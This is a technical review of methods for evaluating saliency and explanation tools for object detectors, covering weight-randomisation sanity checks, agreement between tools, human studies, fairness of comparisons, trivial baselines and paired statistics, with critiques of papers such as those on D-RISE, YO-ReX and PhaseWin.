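Petsiuk and colleagues ran the test on D-RISE and report that scrambling the detector's weights made the maps unintelligible. They give no numbers, but the result is expected. A scrambled detector returns boxes that have little to do with the object, so the similarity scores no longer depend on whether the object was visible, and the weighted sum of masks becomes noise.

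Any tool that relies only on a detector's outputs should pass for the same reason, as long as the scrambling changes those outputs. The test is therefore much more informative about white-box tools. For example, Eigen-CAM summarises a layer's activations, and even random filters can respond to edges, so its map of a scrambled detector might still show an object's outline.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested four gradient-based methods on Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0. The methods were Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. Using 15 COCO images, the researchers randomized each detector's weights in stages, from the last layers backwards. They compared the saliency maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images are in local brightness,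 contrast and pattern.

They also scored the maps by eye on six criteria. A tool gained points if scrambling changed the texture or range of its map, and lost points if the scrambled map looked like an edge drawing, showed artefacts such as a checkerboard, or still highlighted only the object. The highest possible score was 7:

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
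|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the tool. For example, EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units for Guided Backpropagation to act on, so the result is just the ordinary gradients. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of Guided Backpropagation produced a checkerboard that remained after scrambling. A white-box tool that passes on one detector may fail on another, so researchers have to repeat the test for each pair of tool and detector.

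The paper is inconsistent about which tools pass the weight test. Its results section says they all do, because the highlighted pixels, texture and SSIM all changed. Its figure captions say that Faster R-CNN fails, and its conclusion says that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both of the paper's tests. These verdicts differ because nobody has set how much a map must change to pass. SSIM doesn't settle the question either. It stayed high for Faster R-CNN partly because the checkerboards looked alike, even though the centre of the pattern had moved.

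A researcher could set a threshold by running the explanation tool twice on the same trained detector with different random seeds. If the two maps have an SSIM of 0.9, maps from the trained detector and a scrambled one should have an SSIM well below that. This works for tools with a random element, such as SmoothGrad or D-RISE. For other tools, the researcher could compare maps of two different detections in one image.

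The second test in the paper randomizes the training data instead of the weights. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained one SSD detector on correctly labelled sonar images of marine debris, and another on the same images with random class labels and noise added to the box coordinates. They trained the second until it reached 80% mean average precision on its own training set, so it had learned many of the random labels. All four tools gave different maps for the two detectors. For some objects the maps differed only in texture and intensity, so the researchers recommend checking each class separately.

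Failing a randomisation test is not always conclusive. Yona and Greenfeld, as described by Padmanabhan and colleagues, argue that the outcome depends on the images. In a photograph with one large central object, maps of trained and untrained networks may look similar because there is little else to highlight. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed when Yona and Greenfeld used images they had built to contain several objects or parts of objects. Detectors are often used on crowded scenes, which suit this version of the test.

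Passing the randomisation test proves even less. A tool that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights as the seed, would produce a completely different map after the weights were scrambled, so it would pass every time without explaining anything. Randomisation can expose a tool that ignores the detector, but it can't distinguish a faithful map from one that depends on the detector in some irrelevant way.

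### Agreement between tools

Two tools marking the same pixels does not necessarily confirm that either explanation is correct. Calderón-Peña and colleagues compared the maps IncX produces for driving videos with D-RISE maps computed from scratch for every frame. On BDD100K with Faster R-CNN, the maps had an average correlation of 0.94 and an SSIM of 0.86, but the pixel sets extracted from them had an average Jaccard index (the IoU of the two sets) of only 0.33.

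Both figures can be right because they measure different parts of the map. Correlation uses every pixel, including the large areas where both maps are low. Extraction keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, here a little over 1% of the image, so a small shift in the peak matters much more.

An invented example gives similar numbers. Suppose two maps of a 640 by 640 pixel image are smooth round hills, each with a standard deviation of 64 pixels, and one is 32 pixels to the right of the other. Their correlation is about 0.93. If extraction keeps a circle with a radius of 40 pixels around each peak, or 1.2% of the image, the circles have a Jaccard index of 0.34. The actual maps may differ in other ways, but a shift of this size would be enough to explain the numbers. Such a shift would also be hard to avoid, since each cell in the paper's 4 by 4 D-RISE grid would be 160 pixels wide in this image.

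Across the paper's 12 combinations of dataset and detector, the two measures often disagree about where the tools match best:

| Dataset and detector | Correlation | SSIM | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| BDD100K, RT-DETR | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| KITTI, RT-DETR | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| NuScenes, YOLO | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| VIPER, YOLO | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

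The first row has the third-highest correlation of the 12 and the lowest Jaccard index. VIPER with YOLO has the lowest correlation but the fourth-highest Jaccard index, partly because YOLO's explanations on VIPER covered about 12% of the image, and large sets overlap more easily than tiny ones. Calderón-Peña and colleagues describe the results as showing a strong similarity between the maps. That description is fair for the maps as a whole, but not for the extracted explanations.

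Both tools' pixel sets passed a sufficiency test on the detector, and one detection can have several sufficient sets, so the low overlap doesn't show that IncX is wrong. But a user comparing the two explanations would see mostly different pixels.

Interpreting a Jaccard index of 0.33 also requires knowing how similar the maps from two D-RISE runs on the same frame are. D-RISE uses random masks, so its maps vary somewhat between runs, and Calderón-Peña and colleagues used 1,000 masks, a fifth of the number in the original D-RISE experiments. If two D-RISE runs had a Jaccard index of 0.35, IncX would be almost as good as a second run. If the index were 0.90, IncX would be losing a lot of information. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

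High agreement would be weak evidence of correctness, because IncX builds its maps from D-RISE's map of the first frame. If D-RISE highlights the wrong part of a car in that frame, IncX will repeat the mistake in later frames. The comparison does test IncX's main assumption, that the detector keeps using the same parts of an object as it moves. This assumption is most doubtful when a car turns or something passes in front of it, so results for those frames would be more informative than an average over all frames.

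Agreement between tools is stronger evidence when the tools would be expected to make different mistakes. Grad-CAM and ODAM use the same layer and its gradients, so they may share an error. D-RISE and Integrated Gradients have less in common, since D-RISE hides large areas of the image and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at single pixels. Even these two could agree just because both highlight the middle of the object. A smooth blob centred on the predicted box, made without using the detector any further, is a useful control for this. If the blob correlates with D-RISE's maps at 0.90, a tool that reaches 0.94 agrees with D-RISE only slightly more than the blob does.

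### Human judgement

Petsiuk and colleagues also asked people to compare D-RISE maps for two detectors, YOLOv3 and the smaller YOLOv3-Tiny, which have mean average precisions of 55.3% and 33.1% on COCO. They chose 242 objects that both models had detected correctly, so that the detections wouldn't reveal which model was stronger. For each object, participants saw both maps, labelled "Robot 1" and "Robot 2" in random order, and rated which explanation was better on a scale from 2 to −2.

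The study collected five answers for each object from 32 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They preferred YOLOv3's map in 50.2% of cases, YOLOv3-Tiny's in 27.4%, and neither in the remaining 22.4%. The paper describes these figures as shares of users, but shares of 32 users would be multiples of about 3.1%, so they must be shares of the 1,210 answers. Each person gave about 38 answers on average, so a few people with a consistent habit, such as always choosing the tidier map, could have noticeably affected the results.

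D-RISE made both maps, so the study compares detectors rather than explanation tools. It still provides some evidence about D-RISE, because participants would have had no basis for choosing if the maps had looked the same for both detectors. The maps evidently contain some information related to the detector's quality. But the result can't show that D-RISE is better than Grad-CAM, because participants never saw Grad-CAM's maps.

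It is also unclear what people were responding to. They may have noticed that the stronger detector used more sensible parts of the object, or they may have preferred smoother maps. The smaller detector may be less stable when masks hide parts of the image, which would make its maps noisier. Showing participants maps of the smaller detector made with more masks, which reduces the noise, would help separate these two possibilities.

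When participants say which explanation they prefer, they are judging how plausible it looks, so rewarding preferred explanations can favour less faithful ones. For example, if YOLOv3-Tiny detects sinks by their taps, participants might well give a lower rating to the map that shows this.

Researchers can test explanations without a known correct answer by asking people to predict the detector's behaviour. For example, a researcher could show people an explanation map for a detected sink, ask whether the detector would still find the sink with the tap covered, and then cover the tap and run the detector. Each prediction would be right or wrong regardless of how the map looks. If the researcher varied only the explanation tool and kept the detector and images the same, the share of correct predictions would measure how well each tool's explanations help people predict the detector's behaviour.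 A control group making the same predictions without a map would strengthen the test.

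## What makes a comparison of tools fair?

A comparison of explanation tools can mislead, even with a good metric, if one tool explains a different output, gets more computing time or has its failures left out. For example, the YO-ReX study by Kelly and colleagues compares a new black-box tool with one black-box and one white-box alternative, but its design limits what each comparison can show.

### The YO-ReX study

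Kelly and colleagues explained three detectors, YOLOv8n, SSD and Faster R-CNN, on the 3,923 photographs in the validation set of ImageNet-mini, a reduced version of ImageNet. YOLOv8n detected no objects in 210 of them, which left 3,713.

For the black-box comparison, they adapted the classifier tool ReX. For every detected box, they made a copy of the image with everything outside the box masked and ran ReX on it separately, so an image with six boxes needed six runs of ReX. The table sets the query counts for images with ten objects beside the overall difference in explanation size:

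| Detector | ReX queries | YO-ReX queries | Reduction | Size of YO-ReX's sets relative to ReX's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 2,071 | 271 | 7.6 times | 20.7% larger |
| SSD | 2,069 | 483 | 4.3 times | 22.4% larger |
| Faster R-CNN | 530 | 170 | 3.1 times | 52.9% larger |

Kelly and colleagues describe the speed-up as at least an order of magnitude. In their table, only YOLO with 20 objects reaches that, with a factor of 12.

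YO-ReX therefore uses fewer queries but returns larger explanations. Kelly and colleagues attribute the extra size partly to its pruning and partly to detectors being worse than classifiers at recognising small fragments. The second reason can't explain the difference by itself, because both tools explained the same detectors. Extraction may also contribute, because YO-ReX reveals pixels in groups and ReX reveals them one at a time. YO-ReX could therefore return a larger set even if the two rankings were identical.

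### The tools left out

D-RISE, a black-box tool for explaining object detectors, appeared in 2020, about three years before YO-ReX. Kelly and colleagues wrongly call YO-ReX the first such tool, and they used ReX because they believed that none existed. Andres and colleagues also list SODEx, a 2021 tool that explains detectors using methods made for classifiers, such as LIME.

Including D-RISE in the comparison might have strengthened the case for YO-ReX. D-RISE's standard 5,000 masks require about 18 times as many queries as the 271 that YO-ReX needed for ten objects on YOLO. But D-RISE's number of queries doesn't grow with the number of objects, because all detections share one set of masks. The adapted ReX has to start again for each box, which makes it a weak baseline on crowded images.

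The study's white-box alternative was EigenCam-YOLO, which Kelly and colleagues describe as the only existing white-box tool for detectors. DExT, which explains individual detections and supports two of the study's three detectors, had been open source since 2022. Petsiuk and colleagues had also applied Grad-CAM and plain gradients to YOLOv3 when evaluating D-RISE.

Eigen-CAM is a poor representative of white-box tools because it doesn't explain a particular output. Muhammad and Yeasin (2020) present this as a strength in *Eigen-CAM*. They altered photographs slightly to make a classifier change its answer, and Eigen-CAM's maps stayed almost the same. Such stability is useful for locating objects, but the maps can't show why the answer changed. *CAManim* (2023) gives an example where Eigen-CAM highlights a dog when the target class is "cat". A tool that beats Eigen-CAM may not beat white-box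 tools that explain individual detections, such as ODAM.

### Why excluding Eigen-CAM settles nothing

Kelly and colleagues report an average out-of-box share of 30.5% for Eigen-CAM, but give conflicting accounts of whether this is a share of the image or of the explanation. If a map highlights half of the image, 61% of the highlighted area lies outside the boxes under the first reading, and 30.5% under the second.

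It is also unclear which pixels count as "hot", the paper's word for highlighted. One figure caption refers to non-black pixels, so the count may include even the faintest scores. If it does, a map with a sharp peak surrounded by weak scores would look as bad as one that is bright everywhere.

Because of this excess, Kelly and colleagues left Eigen-CAM out of the main comparison. They still conclude that YO-ReX produces significantly better explanations, although they never tested whether Eigen-CAM's top-ranked pixels were sufficient for any detection.

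YO-ReX's extraction procedure could have produced sufficient sets from the other tools' saliency maps. It takes a saliency map, the detected boxes, the image and the detector, and reveals only pixels inside the box, so saliency outside the box would not have affected the result. Eigen-CAM produces a single map for all objects, but the procedure could still have used it, since YO-ReX also builds one ranking for all objects before extracting a set for each box. Calderón-Peña and colleagues later extracted sufficient sets from D-RISE heatmaps in a similar way.

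The study doesn't show how YO-ReX compares with Eigen-CAM on sufficiency, or with any other white-box tool on any measure. Eigen-CAM might well have done badly, because even inside a bicycle's box, its map could give the highest scores to a dog standing in front of the bicycle. But a test would have shown how many more pixels Eigen-CAM needed than YO-ReX.

### The same target and the same question

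Every tool in a comparison should explain the same detections from the same version of the detector, and the same part of each detection. In the D-RISE experiments, Petsiuk and colleagues used Grad-CAM and plain gradients to explain only the class probability, while D-RISE explained the class and the box together. If a researcher scores the maps by how well they preserve the box, D-RISE has an advantage unrelated to black-box access. The researcher can avoid this by scoring all the tools on the class alone, or by giving the gradient-based tools a target that includes the box.

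Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, applied this rule strictly when comparing tools that explain a classifier of real and AI-generated photographs. They required every tool to explain the classifier's raw score, before its conversion to a probability. If a tool couldn't do this, they recorded it as invalid instead of giving it an easier target.

Researchers also have to choose the metric before they see the results, because reasonable metrics can disagree about the same two explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show this for three existing measures of faithfulness. Two of them score a selected part R of the input x, where s is the model's score:

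sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R visible)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(R hidden)

Lower values are better for sufficiency, and higher values are better for comprehensiveness. Suppose a detector finds a dog with a confidence of 0.80. Tool A marks the head. Confidence is 0.78 with only the head visible and 0.70 with the head hidden. Tool B marks half of the head and half of the hindquarters. Confidence is 0.50 with only those parts visible and 0.20 with them hidden. Measured as drops from 0.80, Tool A scores better on sufficiency (0.02 against 0.30), and Tool B scores better on comprehensiveness (0.60 against 0.10).

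Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the explanation's purpose must justify the choice of metric, which is not a neutral technical decision. An engineer who wants to know what is enough to trigger an emergency stop has a reason to choose sufficiency. Someone who chooses the metric after seeing both scores can make either tool look better.

### One output form and one masking value

Differences in the form of the maps can also look like differences in quality. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examines a common implementation of the pointing game, which counts a hit if any of the highest-scoring pixels lies on the object. Maps from tools that score whole regions, such as LIME, often have hundreds or thousands of pixels tied for the highest score, while a pixel-level map usually has one. In experiments on classifiers, picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage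 of LIME and KernelSHAP. Averaging every map over 16-by-16-pixel cells also narrowed the differences between the leading tools.

Comparisons of set size should also use the same extraction procedure for every tool's ranking, with the same step size, rule for ties, and IoU and confidence requirements. Otherwise, part of a size difference, such as the 20.7% on YOLO, may come from differences in extraction.

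The masking value matters even for a simple model. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of two pixel values, where the weights are 2 and 1 and the pixel values are 0.1 and 0.9. Setting the first pixel to zero changes the score by 0.2, and setting the second to zero changes it by 0.9, so the second looks more important. If we instead add the same amount of noise to either pixel, the score changes twice as much for the first.

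*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear models. When the masking value is zero, the tools with the best possible deletion score include RISE and Integrated Gradients; when it is uniform noise, they are plain gradients and SmoothGrad. The paper also tests more than 15 tools on the classifier ResNet50, using over 2,000 photographs, and finds that the deletion ranking depends heavily on the masking value. This gives more reason for caution than the results of Elisha and colleagues, who reported consistent trends for their own metrics.

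The insertion ranking was much steadier across 11 masking values. But 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the classifier's training data. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion mainly gives high scores to tools that quickly make the image resemble the training data again, so its stable ranking could still be wrong.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), which introduced ROAD, found another inconsistency in tests on classifiers. It ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When the removed pixels were replaced with a fixed value, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. With ROAD's fill, which interpolates from neighbouring pixels, the example rankings agreed.

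Testing every tool with the same masking value can still give some tools an advantage. In Kuturin and colleagues' experiments, both the test and one of the tools, occlusion, hid regions by blurring them, so occlusion measured almost exactly what the test scored. On an earlier version of their classifier, replacing blur with the average colour changed whether a family of region-based tools did better or worse than random maps. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with a second value and state which tools used either value to build their maps. ReX and YO-ReX use a masking value in their search, but Grad-CAM does not use one.

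### Budgets and settings

A tool's score can depend on how much computation it uses. On COCO images with Grounding DINO, Gu and colleagues measured an insertion AUC of 0.52 for VPS with 50 regions and 0.55 with 100, but using 100 regions took about four times as many detector runs. Andres and colleagues describe D-MFPP, a variant of D-RISE whose masks follow the image's segments, as a promising alternative when there are few masks. A comparison made with one number of detector runs may therefore not hold with another, so it is better to plot each tool's score against its number of runs.

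A fair comparison should count the runs needed for a whole image as well as for a single detection. D-RISE shares 5,000 runs across all objects in an image, while PhaseWin needs about 537 per object, so PhaseWin uses fewer runs for up to nine objects and D-RISE uses fewer for ten or more.

Gu and colleagues also combine the score and the number of detector runs in a ratio, which amounts to the insertion AUC per 10,000 runs. They report 8.92 for PhaseWin and 0.88 for D-RISE, but give no ratio for gradient-based tools, where it would be misleading. Grad-CAM had one of the lowest insertion AUCs in their table, 0.24, but if its single forward pass counted as one run, its ratio would be over 2,400. A random ranking needs no runs, so its ratio would be infinite. Reporting the score and the number of runs separately is more informative.

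Query counts alone aren't enough to compare black-box with white-box tools, because a backward pass is not a query and takes a different amount of computation. Xiang and colleagues report seconds per object alongside their insertion and deletion scores. Kuturin and colleagues report the time per map, which was 0.14 seconds for one Grad-CAM variant, 15 seconds for RISE and 45 seconds for occlusion. These times depend on the graphics card and on how many masked images the software processes at once, so a fair report states both.

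The query total should include extraction, but it is not clear whether the YO-ReX study's total does. Going from 10 to 20 objects added only 50 queries on YOLO, or five for each extra object. YO-ReX extracts each object's set separately, with a query for every responsibility level it tries, so five queries may be too few to include extraction. Kelly and colleagues also give no running times. Their abstract describes a "negligible overhead" over the running time of YOLO, which is hard to reconcile with 271 extra runs, even if batching makes each one faster.

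A direct way to compare YO-ReX with ReX would be to stop both after the same number of queries, say 300 including extraction, and compare the sets they found. This would show whether ReX's smaller sets come from a better search or just a longer one.

A fair comparison also treats the tools' settings equally. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number and size of D-RISE's masks to balance computation against visual quality, which is reasonable for a default but not necessarily best for small objects. Eigen-CAM users have to choose a layer and, as *CAManim* notes, may also have to choose which principal component corresponds to the object. If they make that choice after seeing the annotated test image, information about the answer leaks into the explanation.

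Tuning only one's own tool creates a similar bias. Suppose that 20 settings of a tool all have a true score of 0.50, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 20 measured scores will average about 0.54 by chance alone. Researchers should either use the default settings for every tool or tune all of them on images not used in the comparison, trying a similar number of settings for each.

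### Trivial rankings as floors

A fair comparison also needs baseline scores from rankings made without consulting the model. A random ranking is the simplest baseline, but photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a ranking that starts at the centre can score much better. *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (2016) compares its saliency maps with both. The maps clearly beat the random baseline but were only slightly better on average than always pointing at the centre.

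*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) also includes a baseline that always picks the centre of the image in its pointing game on COCO. It reports separate results for difficult images, where the target class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. The centre is a less reliable guess for these images, so they test the tools better.

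Kuturin and colleagues used three baselines: random noise, a blob at the centre, and a map of the image's edges. In their pointing game, the target was the part of a photograph that someone had edited with AI. The edge map scored 0.65, occlusion 0.61, the centre blob 0.56 and random noise 0.08. Occlusion scored below the edge map, but it would have looked excellent if random noise had been the only baseline.

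The order changed when the metric was the fall in the classifier's score after deleting the highlighted regions. Occlusion clearly beat the random map, but the centre and edge maps did not. On fully AI-generated images, deleting the centre had less effect than deleting random regions. The strongest baseline therefore depends on the metric, and a tool should have to beat whichever baseline does best.

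Floors can also show that an experiment cannot distinguish between tools. When Kuturin and colleagues ran the deletion test on an earlier classifier, which labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no tool beat the random map. On their final classifier, 12 of the 17 maps did. Without the random map, the first experiment would still have ranked the tools, but the ranking would have meant little.

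A blob at the centre of the predicted box is a stronger baseline for detectors than one at the centre of the image. To test YO-ReX, a researcher could rank the pixels inside each box in random order and run the usual extraction. A second control should randomly rank larger blocks, because detectors may handle scattered pixels badly. If these rankings gave pixel sets almost as small as YO-ReX's, most of the reduction in size would come from the box and the extraction rule.

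### Paired differences with intervals

Some detections are easy to explain and others hard, whichever tool is used. Comparing two averages mixes this variation with the difference between the tools. It is better to subtract the scores for each detection first. If tools A and B score a_i and b_i on detection i, and there are n independent detections:

d_i = a_i − b_i

95% interval ≈ mean of d ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of d) / √n

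Suppose tool A outscores tool B by 0.03 on average over 100 detections, each tool's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.03 to 0.09, which includes zero. Pairing the scores by detection narrows the interval to about 0.01 to 0.05, so the same data support A's lead.

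The pointing game scores each detection as a hit or a miss, so *Playing the network backward* compares tools with McNemar's test, which ignores detections where both tools hit or both miss. Suppose that, out of 200 detections, tools A and B both hit on 150, only A hits on 20, only B hits on 10, and both miss on 20. A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.80. The test statistic is (20 − 10)² / (20 + 10) = 3.3, which is below the usual cut-off of 3.84, so A's lead could easily be chance.

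Detections from the same image are not independent, because they share the scene and sometimes the masks. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by drawing whole images at random with replacement, recalculating the average difference, and repeating the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Kuturin and colleagues had 368 edited photographs made from 217 scenes. Resampling scenes instead of photographs widened their intervals by between 5% and 64% but didn't change the tools' ranking.

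The YO-ReX study gives averages without intervals or the number of images behind each one, and some look odd. The adapted ReX handles each box separately, so twice as many objects should need roughly twice as many queries. Going from 10 to 20 objects multiplied the queries by 1.9 on YOLO but by 8.2 on Faster R-CNN. Perhaps few photographs had exactly 10 or 20 detections, or the objects in one group were much harder to explain. Intervals and image counts would help readers judge how far to trust the reduction factors.

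### Failures and exclusions

Kelly and colleagues dropped the 210 photographs without detections before running either tool, which was harmless because there was nothing in them to explain. Excluding Eigen-CAM was riskier because the decision depended on how its explanations looked. A researcher who drops tools or images after seeing the results can remove the cases that would have changed the conclusion.

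A less visible exclusion may affect the ReX baseline. Kelly and colleagues say they did not run ReX when YOLO found nothing in an image. If this applied to the copies showing a single box, ReX's averages exclude objects that YOLO can't detect without their surroundings, while YO-ReX still had to explain them.

Kuturin and colleagues show that an average can mislead when it leaves out the cases where a tool failed. RISE returned a map for all 200 edited photographs, but only five of the maps contained any positive scores. On those five, RISE scored 0.80 in the pointing game, the highest value in the table. Another tool returned a blank map for every photograph because it was incompatible with the software's implementation of attention. It would have been easy to mistake the blank maps for a weakness of the method, or to drop the tool without mentioning it.

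They therefore report two averages, one over usable maps only and one that also includes failures, scored as zero. They set this rule before the experiment. For their own region-based tool, average overlap with the edited area fell from 0.47 to 0.20 when failures were included. Most of that drop came from photographs in which the classifier had missed the edit, so the lower average depends on both the classifier and the tool.

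Every case in a comparison on detectors starts with a detection, so a score of zero can be reserved for a tool that crashes, returns a blank map or finds no sufficient set. Set size needs a different rule because smaller sets are better, so a size of zero would look like a perfect result. A failed extraction can count as a set the size of the whole image, with the number of failures reported beside the average.

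## What have comparisons of black-box and white-box tools found?

The D-RISE and PhaseWin papers both found that black-box tools outscored white-box ones on detectors. However, each paper was testing its own tool, and some of the white-box tools chosen for comparison ranked pixels hardly better than chance. On image classifiers, one black-box tool came first and another came last or close to it, so the level of access alone doesn't predict how well a tool will do.

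### D-RISE against two gradient-based tools

Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with Grad-CAM and plain gradients, using all the detections that YOLOv3 made on the COCO validation photographs:

| Tool | Pointing game, box | Pointing game, mask | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.966 | 0.846 | 0.562 | 0.044 |
| Plain gradients | 0.730 | 0.520 | 0.456 | 0.046 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.523 | 0.421 | 0.405 | 0.076 |

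D-RISE scored best on all four measures, but it beat plain gradients on deletion by only 0.002. Its lead on insertion was clearer. Deletion and insertion were both scored with the similarity formula that D-RISE uses to weight its masks, while the two gradient-based tools explained only the class probability. This gave D-RISE an advantage, but it can't account for the whole result, because D-RISE had its largest lead on the pointing game, which doesn't use the formula.

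Grad-CAM came last on every measure, behind plain gradients, a much simpler method. This may be because its maps for YOLOv3 also highlight other objects. If Petsiuk and colleagues had used Grad-CAM as their only white-box tool, D-RISE's lead on insertion would have been 0.157 instead of 0.106.

Petsiuk and colleagues also made D-RISE maps for Faster R-CNN, but their table covers only YOLOv3, so it doesn't show whether the order holds on a second detector.

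### More tools on Grounding DINO

Gu and colleagues tested three white-box tools and four black-box tools on Grounding DINO. One of the black-box tools, D-HSIC, scores regions by the statistical dependence between masking them and the detector's output. These are the results for objects in COCO that the detector found correctly, with VPS and PhaseWin using 50 regions:

| Tool | Access | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Pointing game | Energy share |
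|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPS | Black-box | 0.520 | 0.038 | 0.984 | 0.205 |
| PhaseWin | Black-box | 0.479 | 0.042 | 0.989 | 0.184 |
| D-RISE | Black-box | 0.441 | 0.040 | 0.950 | 0.185 |
| D-HSIC | Black-box | 0.378 | 0.044 | 0.733 | 0.186 |
| ODAM | White-box | 0.310 | 0.052 | 0.543 | 0.203 |
| Grad-CAM | White-box | 0.244 | 0.153 | 0.175 | 0.146 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | White-box | 0.211 | 0.178 | 0.191 | 0.129 |

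Gu and colleagues repeated the test on rare classes from LVIS, which has 1,203 object classes, and on RefCOCO, where the model has to find the object a phrase describes. The top five tools on insertion ranked in the same order on all three datasets, with every black-box tool ahead of every white-box one.

The lead over Grad-CAM means little, because Grad-CAM hardly worked on this detector. On RefCOCO its insertion AUC was 0.375, lower than its deletion AUC of 0.424. If both curves used the same masking value, reversing Grad-CAM's ranking would have raised its insertion AUC to 0.424. On LVIS the two scores were nearly equal, as they would be for a random ranking. Gu and colleagues say that gradients in models combining images and text often locate objects poorly, partly because the two kinds of input interfere with each other.

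ODAM is a better test of what white-box tools can do. Its deletion score on COCO was close to D-RISE's, although it needs only one forward and one backward pass per detection, while D-RISE used 5,000 masks. ODAM's maps also had a slightly higher energy share (the share of total importance that falls inside the box) than D-RISE's on all three datasets, and the highest of any tool on LVIS, though the constant offset in D-RISE's maps may have lowered its share. But the peak of ODAM's map, its single most important point, fell inside the box for only 54% of the COCO objects, compared with 95% for D-RISE.

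VPS and PhaseWin had an advantage on insertion because they search for a good insertion order. Gu and colleagues define the aim of an explanation as finding the order of regions that gives the largest area under the insertion curve, then use that area to compare the tools. The function that guides both searches also gives higher scores to regions whose removal weakens the detection, yet D-RISE had better deletion scores than PhaseWin on COCO and LVIS. Three of PhaseWin's researchers, including project leader Ruoyu Chen, had also developed VPS.

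According to the abstract of the PhaseWin paper, PhaseWin achieves over 95% of VPS's faithfulness. On insertion with 50 regions, it passed that threshold only on RefCOCO, where it reached 96% of VPS's score, compared with 92% on COCO and 90% on LVIS.

Some of the differences also come from small samples. Every pointing-game score on LVIS is a rounded multiple of 1/165, which suggests a sample of 165 objects. If so, VPS's score of 0.994 and D-RISE's 0.970 differ by only four objects.

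### Does the order hold on other models and on errors?

Gu and colleagues also ran the four black-box tools on Florence-2. On COCO, VPS had an insertion AUC of 0.768, PhaseWin 0.762, D-RISE 0.748 and D-HSIC 0.535. The order was the same as on Grounding DINO, but VPS's lead over D-RISE fell from 0.078 to 0.020. Its lead on deletion grew, with VPS having a deletion AUC of 0.055 and D-RISE 0.097.

The Florence-2 table includes no gradient-based tools, so it can't show whether black-box tools outperform white-box ones on that model. D-RISE has outperformed Grad-CAM on two detectors, YOLOv3 and Grounding DINO. ODAM is a stronger white-box tool than Grad-CAM, but Gu and colleagues compared it with D-RISE only on Grounding DINO.

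The results are less consistent for the detector's errors, which are often what people most want to explain. For COCO objects that Grounding DINO had missed, these were the insertion AUCs and the average highest confidence in a box whose IoU with the target exceeded 0.5. VPS and PhaseWin used 100 regions:

| Tool | Insertion AUC | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| PhaseWin | 0.216 | 0.329 |
| VPS | 0.210 | 0.301 |
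| D-RISE | 0.154 | 0.256 |
| D-HSIC | 0.110 | 0.195 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.076 | 0.215 |
| ODAM | 0.075 | 0.204 |

All the black-box tools still beat the white-box ones on insertion, but Grad-CAM and ODAM both beat D-HSIC on highest confidence. Grad-CAM also matched ODAM on insertion, although it had done much worse on correct detections. A ranking based on correct detections is therefore not a reliable guide for an engineer choosing a tool to investigate missed objects.

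PhaseWin also scored slightly higher than VPS here, even though it is a faster approximation of the same search. This can happen because a greedy search picks the best region at each step, which doesn't guarantee the best overall order.

### The best gradient method depends on the detector

White-box methods produce very different maps from one another. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared the four gradient-based methods in DExT on EfficientDet-D0, SSD and Faster R-CNN. They didn't include a black-box tool, but their results show how much the choice of white-box tool can affect a comparison.

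They measured seven effects of inserting or deleting pixels. These were changes in the class probability, the IoU, the box's width and height, the two coordinates of its top-left corner, and the total distance its corners moved. They tracked each effect in two ways:

- In the single-box setting, they followed the output that had produced the original detection, whether or not the detector still reported it.
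- In the realistic setting, they used only the detector's final output and looked for a detection with the same class and an IoU above 0.9. If there was none, they gave the class probability a value of zero.

Two curves, seven effects and two settings make 28 metrics. For their overall ranking, Padmanabhan and colleagues used the eight that measure class probability or IoU. They ranked the methods from 1 to 4 on each metric and added up the ranks, so the best possible total is 8 and the worst is 32. The ranks in their table give these totals:

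| Method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad with Guided Backpropagation | 16 | 12 | 13 |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 14 | 17 | 21 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 21 | 19 | 15 |
| Integrated Gradients | 29 | 32 | 31 |

Integrated Gradients came last on every detector, but the order of the other three methods varied between detectors. The paper lists plain Guided Backpropagation as the best method for Faster R-CNN. By the paper's own rule, the SmoothGrad version should be first because its total is lower (13 versus 15).

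Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that all four methods perform similarly across the three detectors taken together, so a small change in the scores might reorder them.

Guided Backpropagation's good results on Faster R-CNN are surprising, since it scored only 1 out of 7 on this detector in the same team's test with scrambled weights. Its deletion scores may be good because removing pixels in the checkerboard pattern of its maps damages the whole object at once. If so, a map could get a good deletion score while showing little about which parts of the object matter.

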